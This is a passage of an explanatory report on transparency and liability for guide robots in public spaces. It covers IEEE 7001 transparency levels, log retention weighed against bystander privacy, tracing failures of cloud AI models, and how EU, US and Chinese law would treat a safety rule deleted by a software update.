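Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard that turns transparency into properties an assessor can check. It grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels for accident investigators are cumulative:

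| Level | What the robot must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around it before and during an accident |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

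A level 2 log would probably show whether someone was steering the Cologne robot at the time. A level 3 log might be needed to tell whether the robot was following a stored routine or a choice made by its own software. A robot could comply with the draft black box standard without reaching level 3, because the standard makes recording decisions optional.

For users, level 1 requires a manual, level 3 a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?". For bystanders, the lowest level requires the robot to be recognisable as a machine and to identify itself when it starts an interaction. The next level adds information about the data it collects. Neither of these bystander levels requires the robot to explain its actions, such as why it pulled up behind someone.

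A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a guide robot with a good manual and no log could qualify. Winfield and colleagues accept that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading and want companies to publish the level for each group. A museum should ask for all five levels.

### Bystanders in the log

A black box that recorded enough to settle every dispute would also hold a lot of information about people who never agreed to deal with the robot. It might include a lost boy's face, a question about insulin, or a visitor's route through a gallery. The IEEE 7001 drafters recognise that transparency can conflict with privacy. In one of their examples, a fictional manufacturer of hospital cleaning robots avoids the conflict by logging decisions but no personal data.

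The museum could do the same by recording "person on crutches, 0.6 m, moved aside" without an image. That entry would be enough to check whether the robot followed its rule once it had detected someone. But if the software misidentified the crutches as an umbrella, the log would contain the same mistake.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the decisions for months and the images for a day, unless a collision, an emergency stop or a complaint triggers the box to save the minutes around it. Sound is harder to justify, since few accidents would need it and it captures the most private material. Keeping images for only a day also leaves people little time to complain. The woman in Macao was in hospital overnight, and a visitor who complained after a week would find the images gone.

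Who can see the records matters as much as how they are stored. In aviation, investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to assign blame, and Winfield and colleagues explain that this encourages people to speak openly. But an injured visitor also needs evidence to claim compensation. The museum could give both sides the robot's log while keeping what staff tell a safety investigator out of disciplinary proceedings. It should not let the vendor alone hold the log, because the vendor may be at fault.

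Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the museum would normally be responsible for personal data in a log it decides to keep. Visitors could ask for a copy of the data about them, but finding one face among 2,880 images a day might require the face recognition that the museum wanted to avoid.

### When the decision came from the cloud

If a vendor's AI model made the decision in the cloud, the robot can log what it sent, what came back and when. This is more useful than it may seem, because it narrows down where the failure occurred:

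| What the log contains | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| No reply before the robot moved | Connection, or the local fallback |
| "Path clear", while the distance sensor reads 0.6 m | AI model, or the image it received |
| "Person ahead, stop", while the wheels keep turning | Control software |

None of these entries explains why the model answered as it did. Any reason the box records is only more text from the same model. Winfield and colleagues raise a similar problem for neural networks in general, which is that someone may be able to inspect every part of a system without understanding its behaviour.

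Investigators can estimate how often a failure occurs by sending the model the same image and instructions many times. If it overlooks the visitor in 30 of 200 trials, they know the failure was not a rare event. They need the exact input and the exact version of the model, because if the provider has replaced the model, a new test is weak evidence about the old one. The contract with the vendor therefore has to cover version records and access to old versions, and the robot should log the model version with every reply.

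### A distance rule disappears

Suppose the museum buys a newly made guide robot in February 2027. Its software keeps it at least 80 cm from people. In April, an update from the manufacturer removes this rule by mistake. The robot brushes past a visitor on crutches, who falls and breaks her wrist. Four EU laws could matter:

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer must make the machine safe and document how |
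| New Product Liability Directive | To products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturer must report attacks, fix flaws and supply security updates |
| AI Act | Bans since February 2025, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | AI providers and deployers have different duties, depending on the use |

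Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must address the risks of contact between the robot and the people around it. If the manufacturer relied on the distance rule to prevent injury, the rule was part of the robot's safety system, and without it the robot may no longer comply with the regulation. In that case, the robot must also keep a record of each version of its safety software for five years after that version is installed. If the manufacturer treated the rule as politeness, that record might not show the change. Authorities can demand the record to check conformity, but the regulation does not give the visitor a right to it.

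The Product Liability Directive is more useful to her. She must prove her injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer that controls its updates cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the update history. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A company that supplied a defective component, including an AI model, can also be liable.

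Her case could depend on when the robot was sold. The 1985 directive applies to robots put on the market before the December 2026 deadline. It was written without software updates in mind, and it lets a manufacturer argue that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. Many of the robots now working among the public will stay under the 1985 rules for years.

The museum would usually not count as a manufacturer, so the visitor would have to sue it under national negligence law. She could argue that the museum should have tested the robot after the update. The museum's position would be worse if its own staff had removed the rule. Under both the Machinery Regulation and the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on a manufacturer's responsibilities.

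The Cyber Resilience Act would matter more if an attacker had deleted the rule. The manufacturer would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting the flaw. For products sold once the Act's main duties apply, the manufacturer will also have to supply security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that a museum can install the fixes and delay the new functions.

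The AI Act would probably add little for this visitor. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include logging and human oversight, until after April 2027. The duties will apply first to listed uses, such as some biometric systems, and later to AI in certain regulated products. The distance rule also may not count as AI if it was ordinary code that compared a sensor reading with 80 cm.

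### Harm without an injury

Suppose the update had instead removed the rule against blocking doorways, and the robot kept a wheelchair user waiting ten minutes to leave a gallery. She would have no injury to claim for under the Product Liability Directive. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but its preamble excludes claims based only on discrimination or a breach of privacy. National equality law might help her against the museum without requiring anyone to restore the rule.

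A few provisions do concern ethical behaviour. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, which comes close to what happened in Macao. It also prohibits control systems from taking machines with varying autonomy beyond their defined task and movement space, a limit that the cleaning robot in Shanghai would have broken.

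The Machinery Regulation and the Product Liability Directive deal mainly with injury, the Cyber Resilience Act with security, and data protection law with personal information. None of them specifies whether a guide robot should serve Alice or Bob first, or whether it should refuse when a teenager tells it to follow a girl. Rules for such cases still have to come from the museum and the people it consults.

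### America and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation for robots that work among the public. The injured visitor would rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A bystander with a privacy complaint may be in a better position in some states, since the lawsuits against Coco and Serve in Illinois do not depend on anyone having been hurt.

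China's Civil Code makes producers liable for injuries from defective products and requires them to act on defects they discover after the sale. China's personal information law limits cameras in public places to what public security needs, unless people consent separately, and requires clear signs. A strict reading would rarely allow a guide robot to store visitors' faces to train AI.

China is also introducing identity codes for humanoids. Police can use a code to identify a robot and, if the register is up to date, find out who is responsible for it. A code would have added little in Cologne, where officers quickly found the robot and its owner but still did not know who or what had chosen its movements. It would help more with a robot that wanders out of a shop, or in Chicago, where residents' complaints about blocked pavements do not always identify the company.
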